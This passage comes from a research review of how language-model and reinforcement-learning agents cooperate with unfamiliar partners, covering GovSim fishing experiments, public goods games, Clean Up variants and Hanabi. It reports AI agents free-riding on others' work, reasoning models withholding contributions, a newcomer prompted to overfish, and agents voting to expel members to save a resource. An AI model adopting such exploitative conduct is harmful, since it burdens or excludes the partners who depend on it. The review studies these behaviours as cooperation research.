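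The result is less clear than the size of the gap suggests. GPT-4 received a written description of the map and the rules, and a hand-written program worked out each path, whereas Melting Pot's reinforcement learning agents normally have to learn all of this from coloured pixels and rewards. OPRE scored so badly with every partner that it may hardly have learned to make soup. The other agents' averages come from only five episodes each. Cross and colleagues also don't report how the agents did with copies of themselves in these tests, so readers can't calculate how far each agent's score fell with a stranger.

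The order reversed in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players walk around collecting tokens that determine whether they cooperate or defect. OPRE scored highest with eight of the ten partners. It averaged 48.8 points across all ten, compared with 40.8 for Hypothetical Minds, which uses GPT-4, and 16.4 for PPO. OPRE and PPO are both reinforcement learning methods, yet the gap between them was much larger than the gap between OPRE and Hypothetical Minds. Whether a language-model agent outscores reinforcement learning can therefore depend on which reinforcement learning agent it is compared with.

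Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE won partly because it collected tokens more efficiently, while GPT-4 often walked past nearby tokens to fetch others farther away. They also note that a fixed strategy can score highly in this game without understanding the partner. Hypothetical Minds outscored OPRE, 52.5 to 37.4, with a partner that copied its last move, because it cooperated more consistently and sometimes forgave a defection. It also punished a partner that defected at first, then cooperated once the partner did.

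In an earlier study, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in another Melting Pot world. The results were similarly mixed, in that the agents were inclined to cooperate but not very good at it.

In a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors, Hypothetical Minds beat nearly all its opponents by a wide margin, while the reinforcement learning agents scored close to zero. Predicting what a stranger will do helps an agent exploit that stranger as well as cooperate, so an agent that scores well at predicting other players isn't necessarily a good partner.

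### Stronger models with different partners

Gemma 2 and GPT-4 are several generations old. A current model would probably lose track of its goals less often, which should raise its score in a Concordia scenario, but it would not necessarily choose to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled.

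Newer models can do well in situations that mix cooperation with competition. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tested Gemini, Grok and GPT models in a game where players negotiate while trying to conquer territory, and found that people performed about as well as the best agents. Because the aim is to win territory, a good result shows that an agent can make useful alliances, but not that it would be a dependable ally.

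*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an extended version of Clean Up. Five agents again share a river, but they first have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. The agents cannot talk, but they can watch one another and keep notes across five trials of up to 400 steps each. The rules and partners stay the same throughout.

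The researchers first tested teams made up of copies of one model. They measured how widely the agents shared the cleaning with

effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ_i s_i²

where s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. If all five do equal amounts, the result is 5. If one does half and two others do a quarter each, it is about 2.7. In nearly every team, the number fell as the trials went on. Agents saw that others were cleaning and decided to concentrate on eating. One wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." For several models, including GPT-6-Sol, total cleaning fell too, and the whole team earned less. Familiar partners were therefore no guarantee of stable cooperation.

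Guo and colleagues then gave each of the five places to a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude's notes show that it had noticed a partner that never cleaned and decided to keep cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except Claude's. But the models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it had with its copies.

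The agents were strangers only in the opening trial, and the researchers used only three versions of the river. They also did not compare the language models with trained reinforcement learning agents. But the experiment shows a problem with judging cooperation by an agent's own reward, as Melting Pot does. By that measure, Claude did badly with strangers and the models that left the cleaning to it did well, even though the group depended on Claude's work. In a companion game with a shared orchard, Claude stopped limiting how much it picked once the others had stripped the trees.

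## Can a mixed group of them preserve a shared resource?

Fisheries, pastures and groundwater, like Guo and colleagues' orchard, can collapse if people take too much. Shared stocks like these, which anyone can draw on, are called common-pool resources. Most experiments on how language-model agents manage them use GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), or a variant of it.

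### A month at the lake

In GovSim's fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all five decisions at once. The agents then learn how much each of them took and discuss the month in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses by falling below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

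If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and r_i(t) is agent i's catch, the next month starts with

h(t+1) = min{ 2 × [h(t) − Σ_i r_i(t)], 100 }

The sustainability threshold f(t) is the largest total catch after which regrowth restores the stock:

f(t) = max{ x : min(2 × [h(t) − x], 100) ≥ h(t) } = h(t)/2

With 100 tons in the lake, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five. They leave 50 tons, which double to 100, and they can do the same every month.

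Suppose one agent takes 40 tons while the other four take 10 each. The group catches 80 tons and leaves 20, so the next month starts with 40. The threshold has fallen to 20 tons, or 4 per agent. If all five then try to take 10 tons, they empty the lake.

The quickest way to restore the stock is to catch nothing for a month, which brings it to 80 tons, and then to catch only 30, which leaves 50 to double to 100. Over those two months, the group catches 30 tons instead of 100, so it loses 70 tons because one agent took an extra 30. If all five share that loss equally, each gives up 14 tons. The agent that overfished still ends up 16 tons ahead, but only because the others help restore the stock.

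The agents make their first catch before they have talked, so they must coordinate as strangers without communicating, as in the lever game. From the second month on, they can talk before each catch.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now several generations old. Each team had five copies of one model and played five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most smaller models used up the resource almost immediately.

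The fishing scenario was easier than the other two. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with three runs per model, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run.

Discussion helped here, although it had lowered success in some household tasks. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models with the best survival rates, the agents over-used the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the threshold. They needed that agreement, because models that chose a catch alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

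The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than the threshold, the resource would shrink next month. Groups that had not already lasted the full year then survived about four months longer on average.

This sentence encourages a moral habit, but it also gives every agent the same number, which can act as a focal point in the silent first month. The useful number is each agent's own share of f(t), which is 10 tons when the lake is full. Curvo and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini fit this reading. Five copies took 20 tons each and emptied the lake without the sentence, but when it was included, each caught exactly 120 tons over the year, the sustainable maximum. To separate the two effects, researchers could try the same moral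 question without a number.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed scenario, in which housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish before the house became unlivable, though doing so left them individually worse off. The underlying mathematics was the same, yet most models that had failed at fishing now lasted the year, including GPT-4o-mini. The agents often discussed a rota, which they never did in the fishing scenario. The researchers suggest that the models had picked up the human habit of rotating household chores. If so, the models did learn a useful convention from human text, but applied it only when the scenario reminded them of it.

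### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative group can survive a disruptive stranger. They let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months and then added a fifth. The newcomer had not seen the group's history and was prompted to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others.

The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. Equality, which is 100 when all agents catch the same amount, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The newcomer missed three months of fishing, which in a full year with otherwise equal catches would lower the score by only about four points.

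The drop in survival is less certain, because it amounts to three runs out of 15. The newcomer also did not always ruin the group. In one run, it took a large catch in its first month but cut back to a sustainable level after the others objected.

This experiment tests whether a group can enforce a norm rather than what happens when two sensible conventions clash, because the newcomer would try to take more than its share even if it understood the group's rule. The group could enforce that rule only by arguing, since it had no way to fine or exclude the newcomer.

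A newcomer could also overfish because its conventions clash with the group's. Suppose it comes from a lake where five fishers take turns, with two catching 25 tons each per month while the other three rest. This is as sustainable as all five taking 10 tons each. But if the newcomer takes 25 tons in its first month, intending to rest later, and its four neighbours take their usual 10 each, the group catches 65 tons and the stock falls to 70. The newcomer looks greedy although it meant to cooperate. A few questions might solve the problem, but a truly greedy agent could answer the same questions and keep overfishing.

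### Groups made of different models

Curvo and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar partners. They mixed DeepSeek-V3, which preserved the lake when grouped with copies of itself, with GPT-4o-mini, which emptied it. They also tried one group with GPT-4-turbo as the stronger model. All agents had the same instructions, and none were told to be selfish.

| Group | Runs lasting 12 months | Average survival (months) | Average catch per agent (tons) |
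|---|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | All | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | All | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 | 32.3 |

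These samples are very small. The researchers planned five runs for each new experiment, but they describe only three for the three-to-two group, and the spread of results in several other mixed groups is also consistent with three runs.

GPT-4o-mini often changed its behaviour after the first discussion. In a published conversation, a DeepSeek agent points out that a GPT-4o-mini agent has caught more than the others, and suggests a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent explains that it took 20 tons to get ahead and agrees to the limit. Curvo and colleagues conclude that a strong model can teach a weaker one to cooperate. But the agents hold this discussion only after the first catch, and by then groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents had done too much damage.

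More surprisingly, four GPT-4-turbo agents grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent failed every time, while four DeepSeek-V3 agents with the same partner always survived. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-4-turbo always survived, a slightly better record than DeepSeek-V3's.

One possible reason is that the agents keep catching the right amount for a full lake after one of them has overfished. If GPT-4o-mini takes 20 tons and its four partners take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The threshold is then 40 tons, or 8 each. If the group still agrees on 10 each, it leaves 30 tons in the second month and 10 in the third. The fourth month then starts with 20 tons, far less than the 50 the agents plan to catch. The real groups lasted 3.7 months on average, which is very close to this.

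Curvo and colleagues write that the stronger agents caught less when the lake was in danger. In the GPT-4-turbo groups, the reduction was evidently too small or came too late to save it.

When all the agents are copies that cooperate from the start, the lake is full every month. An agent that always takes 10 tons therefore behaves exactly like one that takes a tenth of the fish, and both get a perfect score. They behave differently only when a partner makes a mistake. If GPT-4-turbo was following the fixed 10-ton rule, its cooperation was brittle in the same way as that of many self-play agents, although no one had trained it on the game.

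Still, most of the failures in the table come from GPT-4o-mini's weakness, not from a clash between conventions. Mixing two models that each preserve the lake when grouped with copies of themselves, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo, would be more informative, because neither model's incompetence could explain a failure.

### What agents hear about each other

Agents may also treat partners differently depending on how a prompt describes them. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about relationships to GovSim. For example, a prompt might rate John's attitude towards Kate as 1 on a scale from −1 (hostility) to 1 (affection). Other versions described how much the agents trusted or influenced each other. Every agent could see all the statements.

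The researchers combined GovSim's measures into one score out of 100. They tested groups of three agents, using four models and three types of relationship. In 10 of the 12 combinations, groups with entirely positive relationships clearly outscored groups with entirely negative ones. For GPT-4.1, the gap was more than 80 points. The other two combinations both used Qwen 3 32B, and the direction of the effect was uncertain.

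However, positive statements were not reliably better than saying nothing. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, Llama 3.3 70B often did better with them, and the other two sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

In groups of three, describing the agents' relationships as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations, compared with leaving relationships out of the prompt. This matters for unfamiliar partners because a developer might reasonably describe them as neutral. An agent that cooperates well in a test with no description of its partners may do worse once someone adds a neutral one. But all the agents in a team used the same model, so the study measures the effect of the description, not of a truly different partner. The evidence is also limited to five runs per condition.

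Other experiments vary the agents' motives or power. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares all-altruistic, all-selfish and evenly mixed groups. Altruistic groups survived longer with larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but with smaller models they sometimes harvested so little that they starved. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a GovSim-like pool close to its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often when power was unequal.

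### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A free-rider benefits from others' contributions without contributing. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models did this more than ordinary models. Both used public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot instead of taking from a common stock.

In the version from Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven copies of a model play 15 rounds without talking. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so if all seven are in the same group, agent i earns

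(20 − c_i) + 1.6 × Σ_j c_j / 7

where c_i is its contribution. An agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in, so it always earns more in that round by keeping its tokens. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. In each round, agents also choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option.

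| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less than the non-reasoning models. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

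But more reasoning did not consistently mean less cooperation. On average, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, although the results for its high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run. The clearest free-riding came from the o1 models, so it may reflect how OpenAI trained them rather than reasoning in general.

People in the earlier experiment used punishment more often than reward. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Relying on rewards worked well enough among cooperative copies, but it would give a group little protection against a newcomer like the one in GovSim, which gains more from overfishing than from rewards.

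Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies in a one-round public goods game, with 100 trials each. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 and its reasoning version in 2. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23, and its reasoning counterpart R1 never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, from 99 without reasoning to 93 with it. Keeping the money earns a player the most in a game played once, so a model that keeps it may understand the game and simply assume that its task is to earn as much as possible.

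Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, running each mix 100 times. This is the largest experiment here on mixed groups. Groups with more o1 agents cooperated less and earned less. Four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for four o1 agents.

Playing together led GPT-4o to contribute less over time and o1 to contribute more. In groups with two of each, the average contribution rate started at about 58% and ended below 50%, so GPT-4o's contributions fell more than o1's rose. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. A developer who only compared agents in the same group would therefore choose o1, although groups with fewer o1 agents did better.

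Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and neither let the agents talk. In GovSim, agents can object to a partner's catch before the next round of fishing, which might limit free-riding. The difference between models with and without reasoning may also have faded, since the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that recent models of both kinds defect in one-off dilemmas.

### Newer models at a harsher lake

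Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a variant of GovSim where each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive and can save any surplus. An agent that runs short and has no savings leaves the game for good. Five copies of each model played five runs.

| Model | Lake lasted 12 months | Lake lasted and nobody starved |
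|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Newer models still varied widely. Haiku overfished in every month it played, while Mistral Large 3 fished too little, which preserved the lake but starved most of its agents. Because the rules differ, comparing these results with GPT-4o's 53.3% does not show how much models have improved.

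GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record may be largely due to the rules. Its agents caught exactly 70% of the sustainable maximum, with no inequality, as they would if all five took the required 7 tons every month. The rules had again provided a number that copies could easily agree on. Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink to 65 tons, which lowered the sustainable catch to 32.5 tons, less than the 35 the agents needed. They could survive only by saving in the early months, and all five of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs collapsed in the eighth month.

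Rehm also let agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. With a full-sized lake, the share of runs that lasted without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. That gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In a version where the lake could not feed all five agents, extended reasoning raised the same measure from 2.5% to 27.5%. Rehm notes that this runs against the reports of free-riding. But in all 11 successful runs, the agents saved the lake by voting to remove members of the group. Reasoning thus helped them preserve the lake for a smaller group rather than share it among all five. The agents were all copies of one model, so the results do not show whether a mixed group would target the outsider for removal.

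The newest models failed to preserve a shared resource when they could not talk and did not know the rules. In Guo and colleagues' orchard, a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, and the agents have to work out how quickly. Every team of copies of one model eventually stripped the trees, including the teams of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. All eight models earned more than a simple script that eats apples as fast as possible, but only those two were clearly better than the script.

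Claude could keep the mixed group's river clean but not save its orchard, probably because the two games are structured differently. An agent that cleans the river makes the water cleaner whatever the others do, but another agent can eat any apple it leaves on the tree. Preserving a stock therefore depends much more on the least cooperative partner than cleaning the river does.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning agents

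None of these GovSim experiments includes a reinforcement learning agent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) provides the most direct comparison on related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for ten players in two games and revised them three times after seeing the results. In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out. Cleanup is a version of the river game Clean Up in which players lose a point each time they clean.

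The best programs, from Gemini, scored 4.59 in Gathering and 2.75 in Cleanup, while a simple reinforcement learning method scored 0.77 and −0.16. The learning method was a weak baseline, since a hand-written script that just walks to the nearest apple beat it in both games. The language models' programs also had access to the full game state. All ten players ran the same program, so none of them had to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

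Reinforcement learning agents had already been tested with unfamiliar partners in Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot game on which Guo and colleagues based their orchard. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives scores for agents trained on their own reward and for prosocial agents, which were trained on the whole group's reward.

| Agent in the open orchard | With copies | With unfamiliar players, test 1 | With unfamiliar players, test 2 |
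|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO, own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The selfish version of V-MPO, a standard learning method, did worse with copies of itself than agents that acted at random did, because it had learned to strip the trees. Its score was already so low that it barely changed with new partners. The prosocial version had learned restraint, and most of its advantage disappeared when others did not show the same restraint. As with the greedy newcomer, this drop could come more from exploitation than from incompatible conventions.

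Later training methods handle greedy partners better. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), five copies of a trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters and clearly outscored agents trained with other methods. The setup resembles the GovSim newcomer test, but the orchard agents move around a map and cannot talk, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Mosquera and colleagues placed three language-model agents in an orchard with two bots trained by reinforcement learning. This was not a fair comparison of the two kinds of agent, because the bots were the language models' neighbours and made only one move for every two by a language-model agent. To compare them directly, researchers would need to give each kind the same positions, the same information and the same unfamiliar neighbours, and record how each performs alongside copies of itself.

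## Can instructions or training make them more reliable with strangers?

If Alice assumes that the lamp means "cat", she is relying on her partner to think as she does. Her developer could try to correct this with better instructions or further training. Telling the models to expect an independent partner isn't enough, since the prompts in Hayler and colleagues' games already did that.

### A shared test for arbitrary conventions

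Hayler and colleagues propose that developers all add the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to their agents' prompts. It contains general principles instead of rules for a particular game. In their hand-written version, the agent should check each action before suggesting it. It should avoid the action if it uses a signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, or if the players are symmetric and the action assigns roles that they could swap. They add that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

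In Cat and Dog, removing the wall passes this test, but using the lamp fails because "on means dog" would work as well as "on means cat". In their smaller experiment, the researchers paired four models with each other and with copies of themselves. When the prompts included the definition, every pair scored 5 points in every game. Without it, pairs of different models had averaged about 2.9.

The researchers also tried showing the models worked examples of good coordination in three other games instead of the definition. Pairs of different models then averaged about 4.8 points, almost as much as with the definition. But that average includes games in which pairs gambled on the lamp, some winning and others losing 10 points, so the examples didn't make the models reliably cautious. They may have helped, but five games per pair are too few to be sure.

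### What caution costs

The wider test covered nine games and paired each model with a copy of itself. The hand-written definition reduced the failure rate in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers, neither model's rate changed. The results for the other seven games, before and after adding the definition, are below.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | Grok 4.1 Fast: score | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2: score |
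|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
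| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Models sometimes failed less often without scoring higher. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a game counts as a failure if the pair scores 49.5 or less, and always taking the safe option earns 50. Both models switched to that option every time, so their failure rates fell to zero, but Grok lost almost half its points. GPT-5.2's average score fell in three of the five games where its failure rate improved. In the other two, Cat and Dog and the Matrix Game, its score rose so little that the gains could be due to chance.

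The safe option is a poor choice in a game of ten rounds. Suppose Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses wrong. They lose 10 points, but Bob now knows her code. If she keeps using it and he follows it, they earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds and finish with 80. Under the definition, agents should avoid arbitrary conventions even when they have time to establish one.

The definition has another drawback in Brittle Bridge. Adding it raised Grok's average because the bridge stopped collapsing, but doubled its failure rate because each player waited for the other to step on first. One player has to go first, and any rule for choosing that player is arbitrary.

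Hayler and colleagues accept that the definition can make agents too cautious, but they prefer this to agents that rely on invented conventions and fail catastrophically. How much the caution helps or hurts depends on the partner. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, two copies of Grok lost about 46 points by playing it safe. Programs written by different models had averaged only 25.5 in that game, so the safe score of 50 would have been a large improvement for them.

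With the definition, however, those programs' average rose only to 36.2. In Cat and Dog it rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and in the Semantic Selection game the programs began to choose the highest payoff consistently. Elsewhere, the definition did little to close the gap between self-play and cross-play. Hayler and colleagues found that code agents changed their programs in response to the text but seldom handled unusual cases.

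In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition lowered the average score for programs from different models from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points that careful play guarantees. The programs had scored well using A for card 1 and C for card 2, a code that is arbitrary but also a focal point the models share. A rule against arbitrary conventions therefore removes one of the few advantages that a text description gives language models over reinforcement learning agents.

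### A definition found by search

Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to write a definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a candidate text, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote separate programs for the games Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a language-model critic revised any program that did not comply with the text. The search then scored the text by how well the revised programs worked together. It discarded a text only if another did at least as well in both games and better in one, and it repeated the process for 20 steps. Adding examples of failed games to the search did not help, because the proposals often fitted those failures too closely.

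The resulting text is one sentence, about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written version. It tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid those that work only if the partner "infers one specific unstated rationale". It doesn't mention conventions or roles.

When Grok played as a text agent with a copy of itself, it did better with this sentence than with the hand-written definition, even though the search had used only code agents. Programs from different models also improved slightly. Neither definition raised text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi, where players have to give and interpret hints throughout the game.

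Taken literally, the shorter text would also rule out some good plans. In the trampoline–tiger game, Alice's jump works only if Bob infers that she has seen a trampoline. This is a specific unstated reason for jumping, but it is the only sensible one. A better definition would have to distinguish inferences that the rules support from those that depend on a private code.

### Who would have to adopt it?

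Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on a shared definition, a general agreement that zero-shot coordination allows. They compare the definition to the written constitutions that some developers use to make models follow common safety standards.

In Cat and Dog, a developer would benefit from adopting this approach even if no other developer did. Removing the wall works with any Bob who reports the animal he sees, and a Bob who declines to guess from the lamp avoids misreading a code he doesn't know.

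In other games, the definition helps only if both players adopt it. In the Semantic Selection game, programs with the definition agree on the highest payoff, but a stranger without it may still pull the lever with the arrow. The definition acts there as a convention among the agents that have it. The universalization sentence in GovSim may have helped partly in the same way, by giving every agent the same number.

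Human partners are harder to handle because an experienced Hanabi player uses H-Group conventions, which the hand-written definition could classify as arbitrary. An agent that ignored these conventions would miss the player's "play" hints, but one that always followed them would lose lives with partners who meant their hints literally. A usable definition would therefore need to specify what counts as evidence that a partner follows a known convention, such as a statement in the prompt or the partner's behaviour in earlier rounds.

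### Giving human knowledge to a reinforcement learning agent

Developers can also use language to guide reinforcement learning. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes Instructed RL, a method Hu and Sadigh introduced in 2023. It lets a partner specify a convention, such as "when I tell you a card's colour, play that card". A pretrained language model uses this instruction and the partner's actions to assign a probability to each possible response. These probabilities form a prior, a starting preference among the actions. A smaller agent then learns the game through reinforcement learning that keeps its strategy in line with the prior.

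A simple way to combine the two is to choose the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a)

where Q(a) is the number of points the agent expects to earn, p(a) is the prior probability, and λ sets how much the prior counts. Suppose that a partner has just named a card's colour, and that training could build an equally good convention around playing the card or holding it. Each is worth 10 points. If the language model gives playing a probability of 0.8 and holding 0.2, then with λ = 1 playing scores 10 − 0.22 = 9.78 and holding scores 10 − 1.61 = 8.39. The agent learns to play the card. But if holding were worth 12 points, it would score 10.39 and the agent would hold. The instruction thus decides between conventions that are about equally good, a choice that ordinary self-play leaves to chance, without forcing the agent into a much worse strategy.

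A partner that has stated its convention is no longer fully unfamiliar, so the method suits a person configuring an assistant better than it suits two agents that meet without warning. Sudhakar and colleagues also point out that someone has to write the instructions, and that the prior accounts for the other agents' actions but not the rest of what the agent observes.

Their own agent, R3D2, needs no instructions about strategy. Earlier Hanabi agents received the position as a string of bits whose layout changed with the number of players, and they chose from a fixed list of actions. R3D2 instead receives a written description of the tokens, the stacks, the other players' hands and the hints so far. Each possible action is also a short text, such as "reveal blue 2". The network uses a pretrained language model to convert the position s and the action a into lists of numbers, f(s) and g(a),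 and estimates the action's value as

Q(s, a) = f(s)ᵀ g(a)

This multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The network can score any action that someone can write down, so the same agent can play with two, three, four or five players and switch between team sizes during training. It still learns by self-play.

Sudhakar and colleagues report that R3D2 cooperates with separately trained copies of itself, including copies trained for different team sizes, and with agents trained by quite different methods. When it plays with copies of itself, it scores about 18 points in five-player games, not far below its scores in smaller teams. Scores with unfamiliar partners drop more. According to Ramesh and colleagues' summary of Sudhakar and colleagues' results, specially trained agents score a little over 20 points with two players but about 15 with five.

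A likely reason for R3D2's success with new partners is that the wording of its game description makes similar actions look similar. "Reveal blue" and "reveal red" differ by one word, which makes it harder for the network to give them unrelated private meanings. The network that Ma and colleagues built for Hint-Guess had a similar advantage because it compared the features of actions with those of the cards. R3D2's success probably doesn't come from knowing human conventions, since nothing in its description of the game explains how people hint.

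### Teaching a small language model to play Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues trained the language model itself, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. They used HanabiRewards, a collection of games in which a language model had rated every available move from −1 to 1. Qwen3-4B saw about 6,000 positions from games played by OpenAI's o3 and made 16 attempts at each. The training made the better-rated choices more likely.

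Training raised the model's average score from 4.8 to 12.3 when the prompt included the game software's deductions, and from 1.7 to 8.3 when the model had to keep its own notes. Both results were about three points below those of o4-mini, a much larger model. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 64,000 games for each team size averaged 6.4 points at their best. This comparison favours the language model, which was pretrained and learned from a strong player's games, while methods like MAPPO usually need tens of millions of games.

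Some of the improvement carried over to a group guessing game. Ten agents each propose a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Over two sets of 200 games, the success rate rose from about 61% to 72%. The game requires a general coordination skill rather than a Hanabi convention. Agents need to moderate their changes, because the total overshoots if everyone reacts fully to "too low".

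These results don't show that the training helps with strangers. The fine-tuned model's Hanabi scores come from teams of its own copies, and the cross-play experiment used Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, neither of which had this training. Much of the gain may come from understanding the rules better. In one example, the original Qwen3-4B concluded that nobody could play any card because all the stacks were empty, although a 1 can be played on an empty stack. A model that stops making this mistake will be a better partner for anyone. But a model that learns from o3's games may also pick up o3's habits, which would help it play with o3 and could confuse partners with different habits. Pairing the trained model with o3, an unrelated model and the human proxies would separate these effects.

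### Learning when to ignore a partner

In the maze and household tasks, agents often accepted a partner's false statements. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) presents a training method aimed at this problem. In one of its tasks, a logic puzzle, players see four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9 and must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They need to turn over only the U and the 9. If a partner suggests also turning over the 8, the agent should refuse, because no letter behind the 8 could break the rule.

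The method compares the agent's response with the probability it would give the same words if the prompt said that the partner's suggestion could not possibly help. In simplified form, training maximises

task reward − λ₁ × D(agent, reference model) − λ₂ × D(agent, agent told the advice is useless)

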